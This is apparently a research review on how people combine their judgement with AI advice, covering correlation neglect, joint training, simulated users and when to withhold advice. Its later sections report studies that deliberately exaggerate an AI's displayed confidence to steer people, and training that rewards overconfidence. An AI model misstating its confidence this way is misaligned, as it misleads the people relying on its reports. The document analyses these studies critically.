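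Correlation neglect can move a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, the radiologist gives this patient 50% because of a shadow, and the AI gives 20%. Since 20% is twice the base rate, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence raises her estimate, to 69% if she gives it full weight. But the AI analysed the same shadow, so its lower figure would normally be a reason to lower her estimate.

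Something like this happened in the experiment. When the AI gave between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their probabilities, although a Bayesian who allowed for the overlap would have lowered them. The researchers then sorted the readings by what correlation neglect would do to each one:

| Predicted effect of correlation neglect | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI advice |
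|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without overshooting | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. The three changes almost exactly cancel when weighted by their shares, so the average showed no benefit.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which fear of liability should have stopped them from doing, although it could also make them raise their estimates when an AI mentions a possible problem. The model with both under-response and correlation neglect fitted the data much better than the alternatives the researchers tried. However, they did not pre-register this part of the analysis, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the finding that advice left average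 accuracy unchanged.

The error from treating a person's assessment and the AI's as independent depends on how much their evidence overlaps. The fact-checkers could search the web, while GPT-4o could not. The correlation between their assessments and the AI's was only 0.13 for true claims and 0.20 for false ones, so treating the two as independent was close to correct in that case.

### Over-reliance

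People can under-respond to an AI on average and still rely on it too much in particular cases. For example, a radiologist who is rightly confident that a patient is healthy would do better to trust her own judgement than to move towards an AI's uncertain prediction. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment are a starker example of over-reliance.

In the Grether rule, over-reliance is most likely when b is larger than c. For example, a person with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5 has a signal of 10%, and the AI gives 70%. The Bayesian belief is 21%, but this person's belief is 54%, so they accept the AI's answer. Unlike someone who only under-responds, they can be worse off with advice than without it, even if the AI's evidence is independent of theirs.

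The same tool can have both kinds of users. In the radiology experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with the AI, and the estimated weights varied between radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. They also cite a 2026 study in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. Dratsch and colleagues did find that experience protected people against wrong suggestions, but benefiting from the AI also depends on accepting correct ones.

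### Effort crowd-out

The Grether rule takes the person's own signal as given. But people often have to work to get that signal, by reading a file closely or looking something up, and they may do less of this when they have an AI's help. This effort crowd-out weakens their signal, so it can lower the joint outcome even if they weigh the evidence perfectly.

Dell'Acqua modelled this problem in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and tested the model on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. Collins (2024) recounts in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability, and that the data came from an international test of adult skills. A random subset of the recruiters received AI recommendations of either higher or lower quality.

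According to Big Think, recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and made worse judgements than recruiters with a weaker one. They didn't improve, while those with the weaker AI stayed alert and got better at working with it.

A more accurate AI can lead to worse joint decisions if people check it less carefully. Suppose one AI is right 75% of the time, and people correct 60% of its errors without changing any of its correct answers. The joint accuracy is 75% + 15%, or 90%. Another AI is right 85% of the time, but people hardly check it and correct only 20% of its errors. The joint accuracy is then 85% + 3%, or 88%. People would have to correct at least a third of the second AI's errors to reach 90%.

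The drop in effort seems to vary a great deal. Agarwal and colleagues put it at nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's study, while the fact-checkers in their own study reduced their effort by about 10% when they could see the AI assessment. The fact-checkers cut back mostly on claims where the AI was confident, and the quality of their own signals hardly fell overall. The radiologists spent about 4% longer on each patient with the AI than without it. They may have felt they had to read the X-ray in full whatever the AI predicted, whereas a recruiter can skim résumés.

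### Recommendations as reference points

The patterns so far all concern people's beliefs. In McLaughlin and Spiess's theory of recommendation-dependent preferences, AI advice changes people's preferences because wrongly overruling it carries an extra penalty.

McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the penalty from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. If the recommendation becomes the reference point, a bad outcome after overruling it counts as a loss, even when nobody else finds out. The penalty can then arise without audits or a public backlash, so removing audits would reduce the problem without ending it.

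In one illustration of the model, the judge and the tool each have a private number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The defendant reoffends if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. Wrongly jailing and wrongly releasing someone are assumed to be equally bad, and the tool recommends detention whenever its number is at least 0.5. When the tool recommends detention, a judge who cares only about being right releases the defendant if her own number is below 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time. If a wrongful release feels twice as bad to her when the tool has recommended detention, the highest risk of reoffending at which she will release someone drops from 50% to 33%. She then overrules a sixth of the tool's detention recommendations, and her error rate across all cases with such a recommendation rises from 12.5% to 13.9%.

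The judge in this example estimates every risk correctly, so teaching her about probability wouldn't help. A weight b above 1 wouldn't describe her properly either, because only her threshold changes, not her belief.

McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies in which advice changed how people weighed risks. Albright (2023) isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found this change among judges. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2021), risk assessments led people to give more weight to perceived risk and less to other factors that mattered to the decision. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that judges dread errors made against a recommendation more than other errors. A risk score might also change decisions just by drawing attention to risk.

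### What a designer must measure

The measurements a designer needs depend on what they plan to change. To decide which cases to automate, they may only need to know how often people are right at each level of the AI assessment, not why. An overall average isn't enough, because in the radiology experiment it hid a clear benefit for some readings and clear harm for others.

To change how people respond to AI advice, the designer needs to know why they go wrong, which requires seeing what they think without the AI. The most direct way is to have the same people judge the same cases once with the AI and once without, some time apart, but this takes a lot of expert time. The designer can then estimate b and c, and check how closely people's assessments correlate with the AI's among cases with the same true answer. A strong correlation means people may count the same evidence twice.

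It also helps to record a probability with each decision, as the radiology experiment did. If advice changes a judge's decisions but not her probabilities, her threshold for deciding has moved. Time spent and sources opened are reasonable measures of effort, but a person can spend a long time on a case without thinking hard about it.

Over-reliance is hardest to measure when the AI is accurate, because it shows up only when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in 95% of cases, a person who reviews 60 cases will see about three errors, too few to tell how reliably that person catches errors. A designer can pool results from many people or add cases that the AI gets wrong. But the added errors make the AI look less reliable, and people who notice may check it more carefully than they would at work.

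## Training the model for the joint result

Once a designer has estimated how people respond to advice, they can build that estimate into the model's training. This joint training optimises the combined human and AI result instead of the model's standalone accuracy.

### Accept or solve

In their paper on the best teammate, Bansal and colleagues assume that people respond to the AI in a very simple way. The AI recommends an answer and states its confidence, which is the probability that the answer is right. The person either accepts the answer without checking it, or ignores it and solves the case alone. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one loses β. Solving the case also subtracts λ for time and effort, whatever the result.

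| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let p be the AI's confidence and a the chance that the person solves a case correctly, which the model takes to be the same for every case. The expected payoffs are

accepting: p − (1 − p) × β

solving: a − (1 − a) × β − λ

A person who believes the AI's stated confidence and wants the highest expected payoff accepts when

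p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

The main experiments use a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1. With these values, the person never makes a mistake when solving a case, but the effort uses up half the reward. The confidence threshold is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. At 75% confidence, accepting has an expected payoff of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, the same as solving.

Training needs a score for each past case, where the designer knows the right answer. If the person would solve the case, the score is 0.5. If the person would accept the AI's answer, the score is (1 + β)q − β, or 2q − 1 here, where q is the probability the AI gave to the right answer. The average score is the team's expected utility. For a question with two possible answers, it works like this:

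| Probability the AI gives the right answer (q) | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Accepts the right answer | 0.9 |
| 80% | Accepts the right answer | 0.6 |
| 60% | Solves the case | 0.5 |
| 40% | Solves the case | 0.5 |
| 10% | Accepts the wrong answer | −0.8 |

Raising q, the model's probability for the correct answer, from 40% to 60% corrects its recommendation and so improves its standalone accuracy, but the team's result stays the same because the person solves the case either way. A jointly trained model can be less accurate on such cases if that helps it do better on the cases where people will accept its recommendation.

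The flat stretch in the middle of the table makes training difficult. Training algorithms calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the score (the gradient) and move the parameters in the direction that improves it. While q is between 25% and 75%, a tiny change doesn't alter the score, so the gradient is zero. A new model with random parameters is unsure about most cases, so the algorithm gets almost no information about how to improve it. When Bansal and colleagues trained a model this way, the score stayed constant throughout. They avoided this by starting from a model they had already trained for accuracy, which was confident about many cases.

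### Higher expected utility, worse decisions

Bansal and colleagues tested joint training on two synthetic datasets and four real ones. One of the real ones was MIMIC, hospital records that the model used to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. With a linear model, joint training lowered accuracy on MIMIC by 0.004, from 0.881, and raised expected utility by 0.066, from 0.694.

But the researchers also scored the decisions themselves, counting 1 for each right answer accepted, −1 for each wrong answer accepted and 0.5 for each case solved. The team's score on this measure, which they call empirical utility, fell by 0.035, from 0.800. It fell on all four real datasets, for both linear models and small neural networks, and rose only on synthetic data.

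Expected utility scores a correct answer that the person accepts as 0.6 if the AI was 80% confident and 0.98 if it was 99% confident, while the other measure scores it as 1 in both cases. Training can therefore raise expected utility by making the AI more confident, without improving any of its recommendations.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on 80 clear cases and 65% of the time on 20 unclear ones. Its confidence matches these rates at first. Training then doubles the log-odds of every prediction.

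| | Confidence on clear cases | Confidence on unclear cases | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% (accepts) | 65% (solves) | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| After | 99% (accepts) | 78% (accepts) | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The AI recommends the same answers as before, but it now seems confident enough on the unclear cases for the person to accept its answers. It is wrong on 35% of those cases, all of which the person would have solved correctly. In this example, expected utility rewards overconfidence, although Bansal and colleagues say that it encourages calibrated confidence. Something similar probably happened with the jointly trained MIMIC model, since it made more high-confidence predictions than the accurate one.

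On one of the credit datasets, the method failed in the opposite direction. The model learned to make low-confidence predictions on every case, which left the person to solve them all, for a utility of 0.5. The original model's expected utility was 0.487, slightly worse than having no AI, but its empirical utility was 0.575, so training removed the benefit it had provided in practice.

Bansal and colleagues checked whether the algorithm had got stuck on a poor solution. They cut each dataset down to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model. On five of the six datasets, the model with the highest expected utility still had lower empirical utility than the ordinary one. When they searched for the highest empirical utility instead, they found models that beat the ordinary one on four datasets, though by no more than 0.007 on real data. Models that lead to better decisions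 therefore exist, but maximising expected utility doesn't reliably find them. Exhaustive search is impractical for larger models, and gradients don't help maximise empirical utility, because it stays flat until a case crosses a threshold and then jumps.

These results also depend on simulated people who follow the acceptance rule perfectly. The paper makes a good case that the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate, but its evidence that joint training improves real decisions is weak. A designer who uses a target like this should choose between the trained models by comparing the payoffs of their decisions on new cases.

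### Weighting cases by the person's confidence

Unlike Bansal and colleagues, who assume that people respond to the AI's confidence, Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024) assume in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* that people respond to their own. In their model, a person keeps their own judgement if their confidence in it, C, is above a threshold τ, and otherwise accepts the AI's answer.

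The total loss then has two parts:

team loss = the person's loss on cases with C > τ + the AI's loss on cases with C ≤ τ

Training the AI can only change its own part. If the designer knows τ, the best approach is to train on the cases below it, with equal weight, and ignore the rest. In practice, τ varies between people and from one moment to the next. Let F(C) be the probability that τ is below C. The person then accepts the AI's answer on a case with probability 1 − F(C), so that is how much the AI's loss on the case contributes to the expected team loss. The optimal training weight is therefore

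w = 1 − F(C)

If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the weight becomes w = 1 − C. A case where people are 40% confident gets a weight of 0.6, six times that of a case where they are 90% confident.

This solves the gradient problem, because the designer can fix the weights before training and then use an ordinary training method. Bansal and colleagues also considered weighting cases, but their weights would have depended on the AI's confidence, which changes during training, and training tended to oscillate in their early attempts.

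Giving extra weight to cases that people get wrong doesn't help when they are confident, because they will ignore the AI even if it improves. In Mahmood and colleagues' simulations, weighting cases by people's confidence worked better than weighting them by people's accuracy, especially when confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The method helped most when the standard AI was strong on the same cases as people, and less when their strengths already differed.

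Mahmood and colleagues then tested the method on people, who classified images of five everyday objects, such as churches and golf balls, and five dog breeds. In a pilot study, 206 online workers classified images without AI. The researchers used agreement between workers as a stand-in for confidence, and trained a model to predict it for other images. In the main experiment, 130 people classified 18 images each, with advice from either a standard AI or one trained with the weights.

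| | Person alone | Standard AI alone | Weighted AI alone | Person with standard AI | Person with weighted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dog breeds | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All images | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The weighted AI is a real system like AI B in the worked example. It was much worse than the standard AI on the easy images and better on the hard ones, and people made better decisions with it. They mostly recognised its mistakes on everyday objects. They also did slightly better on objects than people with the standard AI, although Mahmood and colleagues call this gain insignificant in their text and mark it as significant in their results table.

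The experiment is good evidence that joint training can work with real people, at least on a task like this, but weaker evidence that the resulting team is worth having. The standard AI alone was right on 73% of the images, only two points below the best team. The researchers stopped training both AIs early, at around human accuracy, because a fully trained model would have been extremely accurate and left people little to add. If automation had been allowed, a designer would have trained the standard AI fully and let it decide.

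### Complementing people without losing their trust

An AI that mistakes a golf ball for a parachute may lose people's trust, and they may then ignore it on dog breeds too. The threshold rule leaves this out, but the model by Amin and colleagues that shrank B's lead over A in the worked example includes it. Let r be the AI's rate of agreement with people where they feel confident, which is also how often they accept its answer where they feel unsure. On the unsure cases,

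team accuracy = r × AI's accuracy + (1 − r) × person's accuracy

With AI B, where r is 0.68, raising the AI's accuracy on hard cases by one percentage point adds 0.68 points to joint accuracy on those cases. Raising its agreement with the person on easy cases by one point adds 0.25 points, which is the AI's 25-point lead over the person on hard cases multiplied by 0.01. The team therefore loses more from people's distrust of the AI when the AI is better on hard cases.

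A single model may have to give up some performance on hard cases to agree more with the person, or the reverse. Amin and colleagues prove, for simple models such as logistic regression, that if the two goals keep conflicting as the model gets close to the one that best imitates the person, the loss on hard cases per unit of agreement gained grows without limit. This happens because each further step adds less agreement, while the loss on hard cases need not shrink.

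Amin and colleagues use an ensemble of two models. They train one to predict the person's own judgement, with most weight on cases where people are confident, and the other to predict the truth, with most weight on cases where people are unsure. Ideally, the system would show the imitating model's answer whenever the person feels confident, but it can't observe that feeling. Instead, it compares the imitating model's confidence that it matches the person with the other model's confidence that it is right, and shows the more confident model's answer. They prove that this method is nearly as good as knowing the person's confidence, provided both models are well calibrated and the imitating model is the more confident one wherever the person feels sure.

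They tested the ensemble on the same images of objects and dogs, but with simulated people whose accuracy and confidence came from the pilot data. Working alone, the simulated people were right on 65.1% of images.

| | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model trained to complement | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
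| Ensemble | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Of the teams, the ensemble's did best, but the ensemble did better alone, so the simulated person made its decisions worse. It is also unclear how much of the team's gain came from trust, because the researchers stopped training early here too, and combining two models with different strengths probably recovered much of the accuracy lost by doing so. A fairer test would compare the ensemble with a standard AI that is also right on 82.6% of images.

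The simulated people follow the same reliance rule that the method assumes, and that rule may exaggerate distrust. Mahmood and colleagues' weighted AI beat the standard one by seven percentage points with live participants, while the model trained to complement people beat the standard one by less than one point in the simulation. The models weren't identical, and live participants saw only 18 images each, so they had little time to lose trust. Still, the difference is large enough that a designer should measure the loss of trust before sacrificing accuracy to prevent it.

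Agreement may also cause harm that the rule leaves out. The imitating model copies people's confident mistakes as well as their correct judgements. Under the rule this is harmless, because people who feel confident ignore the AI, but a real doctor might take its agreement as confirmation and stop looking. Changing how the AI's confidence is displayed can also influence trust, without any retraining. Some systems learn when to consult a person instead of advising on every case.

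### Language models trained on whole conversations

With a language model, the joint outcome usually comes at the end of a conversation. A user asks for a program or an essay, corrects the first attempt, and either gets something usable or gives up. RLHF usually rewards each answer separately, so a model may earn more reward by guessing what the user wants than by asking.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model's answer according to the conversation that follows it. For each possible answer, another language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward combines how well the final result meets the user's goal, a penalty for length, and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. In one example, a user asks for code to split a text file into words. The ordinary model assumes that the user also wants common words removed,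 so its final program is wrong. The model trained with this reward asks the user first and produces a correct program.

The researchers applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards. With simulated users, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 9.3% to 13.0%, and accuracy on maths problems rose from 11.0% to 16.5%. Instructing the original model to ask more questions achieved about half the gain in programming and less than a third of the gain in maths. Wu and colleagues also tested the model with 201 real people, who wrote a document over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. The participants rated their own documents, so the study doesn't show whether an independent reader would have found the documents better.

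Training also made the model less likely to answer clear questions directly. On a test with both ambiguous and clear questions, the share of clear ones it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%, while the share of ambiguous ones on which it asked for clarification rose from 16% to 53%.

The simulated user in this kind of training is a response function, and a poor one can make the training useless. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant against different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model prompted to play the role, and another was a model they had trained on real people's messages to ChatGPT.

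The assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 against the role-playing user. But when 283 real people compared assistants side by side on writing tasks, they chose it over the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They chose the assistant trained against the more realistic user 58.1% of the time. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write clear, well-organised messages, while real users leave things out and change direction. Using a larger role-playing model didn't significantly help, but using a larger model trained on real conversations did.

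Suh and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about CollabLLM's simulated scores, since that project also used a role-playing simulator. It doesn't cancel CollabLLM's gains with real people, because the two projects used different assistants and rewards. The realistic simulator's advantage was concentrated in open-ended work, and on a benchmark of real users' requests it brought no significant advantage over the role-playing one in maths or coding. For a tool that helps people find correct answers, the benefit could be much smaller than expected from the 58% figure.

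Later work mostly keeps the simulated user and changes the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user that also rates each answer from 1 to 5. Using its ratings as the reward produced assistants about as good as those trained with a separate judge, with less than half the computation. However, the simulated user learned from ratings that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred from the conversations, not from ratings the users gave themselves.

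Some tasks have a result that a computer can check, such as whether the correct booking exists at the end. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes two systems, MUA-RL and UserRL, that train agents with simulated users and reward this final result. This reward is closer to the joint outcome than a rating is, but it credits every step equally, including mistakes the agent later repaired. The paper proposes using the user's next message to judge each step as well. *MIMESIS* (2026) similarly combines task rewards with notes based on the simulated user's thoughts and reactions.

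Developers could also train without the simulator. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes training directly on people's real replies to a model's answers. Those replies may contain little explicit judgement. In the ChatGPT conversations that Naous and colleagues used, Gemini classed 14% of replies as criticism and 1% as praise. Wen and colleagues' experiment also showed that a satisfied reply doesn't prove the answer was right.

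## Choosing what advice to show and when to show none

A hospital that buys an AI tool usually can't retrain it, but may be able to choose what its doctors see. The hospital could show them the model's recommendation on every case or only on some, and could display the model's confidence accurately or in altered form.

### Which decisions a recommendation changes

McLaughlin and Spiess analyse a recommendation the way a medical researcher analyses a treatment. When a manager considers an applicant, the tool can recommend hiring, recommend against it, or give no recommendation. The decisions she would make in each of these three situations are her potential decisions. She makes only one of them for each applicant, so the designer never observes the other two.

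Three yes-or-no decisions can combine in eight ways, some of them strange. A manager might hire only when the tool advises against it, or change her mind whenever she gets any recommendation at all. McLaughlin and Spiess exclude such patterns with a monotonicity assumption, which says that a recommendation either moves the person towards the recommended action or has no effect. Four patterns remain:

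| Manager's response | Tool advises against hiring | No recommendation | Tool advises hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores advice, would reject | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Ignores advice, would hire | Hires | Hires | Hires |
| Complies, would otherwise reject | Rejects | Rejects | Hires |
| Complies, would otherwise hire | Rejects | Hires | Hires |

The designer then needs to know only what the manager would decide about an applicant without a recommendation, and whether she would follow one. The assumption is reasonable for a sensible tool, but it could fail if, for example, managers noticed that the tool often recommended bad applicants.

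A recommendation to hire makes a difference only for applicants the manager would reject without it but hire with it. It helps if hiring those applicants is better, on average, than rejecting them. Suppose 100 applicants look identical to the tool and 70 of them would be good employees. A tool built for accuracy recommends hiring them all. The manager has interviewed them, and without advice she would hire 60 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones, which makes 80 correct decisions. With the recommendation, she hires 12 more, of whom 3 are good and 9 are bad, and her correct decisions fall to 74. The tool should have given no recommendation, even though its advice was right for 70% of the applicants.

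### The hiring experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess tested these ideas in an online experiment in which 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants saw the role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm saw only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who reasoned perfectly from either the role or the personality type alone would be right 76% of the time.

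A control group had no advice. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Recommends hiring | Recommends against | No recommendation | Participants' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | All types | 69.5% |
| Predictive | B, C, D, E | A | – | 76.2% |
| Complementary | B, C, D | A, E | – | 81.6% |
| Triage | D, E | A | B, C | 78.8% |
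| Complementary triage | D | A, E | B, C | 80.1% |

The predictive algorithm gives the most accurate advice possible from personality type alone. The complementary algorithm gives the same advice except on type E. Three of the five type E applicants are good, so the predictive algorithm recommends hiring them. But two of those three are engineers, whom participants could recognise as good without advice. Only one of the three type E applicants who aren't engineers is good, so the complementary algorithm recommends against type E and relies on people to overrule it for engineers.

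If every recommendation took effect, the complementary algorithm would be right on 72% of applicants and the predictive one on 76%. But participants did more than five points better with the complementary algorithm than with the predictive one. Those using the complementary algorithm also beat the control group and the best that any algorithm could do alone, so the combination showed complementarity.

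The two triage algorithms give no recommendation for types B and C, because someone who knows the role can judge those applicants correctly without help. A perfect reasoner using the complementary triage algorithm would make one mistake in 25 decisions. Participants using it made about five, and did no better than those with the simpler complementary algorithm. Withholding advice works only as well as people decide without it. Without advice, participants tended to hire each type of applicant about as often as that type was good, when they would have done better by always making the likelier choice.

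Participants in the experiment could see a chart of the whole applicant pool and the algorithm's rule, which made it unusually easy to know when to overrule the algorithm. Even so, 376 of the 961 participants who had an algorithm answered a question about it incorrectly, and the differences between algorithms were largely insignificant in that group.

The researchers also knew how role, personality and ability were related. An employer might have only records of decisions that managers made without the tool, and may never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. If the employer does know the outcomes, McLaughlin and Spiess propose looking for groups in which people often make the same mistake, recommending the opposite decision for those groups, and giving no recommendation for the rest. All type D applicants were good, but the control group rejected about a third of them, so a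 recommendation to hire type D can only help.

It is harder to choose the advice for type E. The control group hired 67% of these applicants. Of those it hired, 36% were bad, and of those it rejected, 53% were good. If people are equally likely to follow advice whether they would otherwise be right or wrong, the method recommends hiring type E. It recommends against hiring them, as the most successful algorithm did, only if people are at least about four times as likely to follow advice when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would be right. The employer can't learn that ratio from records of unassisted decisions, so it would have to try out some recommendations.

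An employer could test several algorithms and then, for each personality type, copy the recommendation from whichever algorithm did best on that type. In this experiment, that method produces the triage algorithm, which scored 2.8 points lower than the complementary one. If people's responses to each recommendation didn't depend on the algorithm's other recommendations, this combination would, apart from chance, do at least as well as every algorithm in the trial. The result suggests that their responses did depend on the other recommendations, and that a designer should test a complete set of recommendations before adopting it.

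### Advice that people only sometimes follow

In some tasks, such as a course of medical treatment, each decision changes what comes later. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) study such sequences in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. In their model, the person follows each recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does what they usually do.

Suppose a doctor usually prescribes a standard drug that cures 70% of patients. A new drug cures 80% if she raises the dose at the second visit, but only 40% if she doesn't. She isn't used to the new drug, so without advice she would neither prescribe it nor raise the dose. The best plan to carry out is to prescribe the new drug and then raise the dose. If the AI recommends this plan, the share of patients cured is

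(1 − θ) × 70% + θ × (θ × 80% + (1 − θ) × 40%)

| Adherence level (θ) | Cured if the AI recommends the new drug | Cured if the AI recommends the standard drug |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.0% | 70% |
| 90% | 75.4% | 70% |
| 75% | 70.0% | 70% |
| 60% | 66.4% | 70% |
| 30% | 64.6% | 70% |

If the doctor follows the AI's advice less than 75% of the time, the AI should recommend the standard drug. If it recommends the new drug, she too often starts it and then ignores the advice that makes it work. The joint outcome is then worse than if she had always ignored the AI or always followed it.

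Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from recommending the ideal plan can be arbitrarily large, and that advice designed for the correct adherence level never does worse than current practice. In their simulations, the loss depended heavily on people's existing habits. In a machine-maintenance problem where operators would otherwise never make repairs, recommending the ideal plan gave results up to 13.34% worse than the best advice, and it was the best advice only when adherence was at least 88%. In a simplified drug-dosing problem, the loss reached 6.52% if doctors usually gave a low dose but was close to zero if they usually gave a high one.

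When decisions don't affect one another and people follow all advice at the same rate, that rate changes how much the advice helps but not what to recommend. The best recommendation can change if people reject some advice more often than other advice. Suppose raising a dose to 40 mg would bring a benefit of 10 points and raising it to 20 mg a benefit of 6, but doctors would follow the larger change 20% of the time and the smaller one 60% of the time. Recommending 40 mg would gain 2 points on average, and recommending 20 mg would gain 3.6.

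Some evidence from real workplaces supports adjusting advice in this way. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a 2022 study by Sun and colleagues of software that recommends box sizes in Alibaba's warehouses. The researchers modified the recommendation for orders where workers were more likely than not to overrule it. Workers then rejected 19.3% fewer recommendations, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

To do this, a designer must estimate adherence. That is difficult when the advice matches what the person would have done anyway, because nobody can tell whether they followed it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that a designer who knows only a range for adherence can guard against the worst case by designing for the lowest value in that range. In the example above, if adherence could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, the cautious choice is the standard drug.

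### Silence as an option

In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) extend this kind of model by letting the AI give no advice and by adding a penalty for each piece of advice it gives. The penalty represents the annoyance of constant interruptions to someone driving or playing a game. They prove that the best policy gives advice only when advising now, and then advising optimally, improves the result by at least the penalty compared with giving no advice for the rest of the task.

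The gain from giving advice on a single decision is the increase in the chance that the person takes the better action, multiplied by how much better that action is. Suppose a wrong turn delays a driver by ten minutes, and an interruption is as bad as a one-minute delay. Advice that raises the chance of taking the right turn from 70% to 94% saves 2.4 minutes on average, so it is worth giving. If the driver would take the right turn 95% of the time anyway, advice can save at most half a minute on average, so the system should stay silent. It should also stay silent for a driver who often goes wrong but hardly ever takes advice.

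A higher cost for giving advice leaves only the most valuable advice, so a designer can vary the cost to find the moments when advice matters most. Chen and colleagues' learning method covers every cost at once, which would let users choose how much advice they want.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, directly measure the effect of showing information. For each kind of case, they estimate how often people err without and with the AI's prediction. The value of the information is the reduction in the error rate. If people get 30% of some cases wrong without the prediction and 20% wrong with it, the value is 10 percentage points. If the figures are 10% and 15%, the value is −5 points, and the system should withhold the prediction even if showing it has no other drawback. When the system can show only a limited number of predictions, it should start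 with the cases where the value is highest.

The estimates require data in which different people judge the same cases with and without the prediction. Giacchetta and colleagues estimate the errors separately for each possible true answer, because a prediction might help people spot fraudulent emails but make them doubt legitimate ones. Mistakes in the estimates can make the rule worse than never showing anything, but the researchers prove a limit on how much worse, which depends on the size of the mistakes.

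The researchers compared the rule with letting people decide when to see the extra information. In two user studies, people did better with the rule or about equally well, depending on the task. The researchers suggest that the advantage varied because people followed the AI's predictions less when the system showed them automatically than when people had asked for them. If so, part of a prediction's value comes from people having asked for it, and designers can't use data on requested predictions to estimate the effect of showing predictions automatically.

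Advice can also adapt to the person during the task. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) designed an AI that interacts with its user and is meant to advise only when this is likely to help them. In a large experiment, people made significantly better decisions with it than with advice that followed a fixed scheme. They also responded better to the advice they received. A designer who counts only the cases where silence prevented a mistake would miss this second benefit.

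### Exaggerated confidence

A designer who knows that people under-respond to an AI could make it look more confident than it is. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this on four tasks in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants judged which of two periods a painting came from, which of two cities a photo was taken in, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or what a person's income level was, based on census data.

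The researchers first collected responses from 246 online participants. Each participant answered 32 questions by moving a pointer along a scale, and the pointer's position showed both their answer and their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The "AI" answer was the average of earlier participants' answers, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

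Participants changed their answer only about half the time, so Vodrahalli and colleagues modelled the response function in two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person will change their answer after seeing the advice, and another predicts by how much. Both use the person's first answer, the AI's confidence, whether the person and the AI agree, and traits such as age and education.

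The researchers then used this model to find the displayed confidence that would lead to the most accurate final answers. They left the AI's recommended answer unchanged and altered its confidence in that answer with the formula

log-odds shown = α × true log-odds + β

If α and β are both 1, a confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and 90% appears as 96%. With the values that worked best in simulation, the AI showed fairly high confidence even in its least certain answers.

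In the main experiment, the researchers recruited 50 new participants in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The gains were larger on paintings and cities, where the AI was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than on sarcasm and income, where it was right 78% of the time. When the researchers repeated the paintings and cities tasks with participants in the United Kingdom, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 and 1.7 percentage points, respectively. The improvement was statistically significant when they combined the data from both countries, but the figures for single tasks are rough because each group had only about 25 people.

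These gains don't show that people used the AI's confidence more skilfully, because the AI was more accurate than the average participant on every task and almost anything that pushed people towards its answers would have helped. In a further test on paintings, the researchers showed some participants the same high confidence on every question, which removed all information about when the AI was unsure. This raised accuracy about as much as the exaggerated confidence did, after adjusting for people's first answers. The highest final accuracy of any group in that test was 82.7%, compared with 90% for the AI alone, so automation would have worked better than exaggeration if it had been possible.

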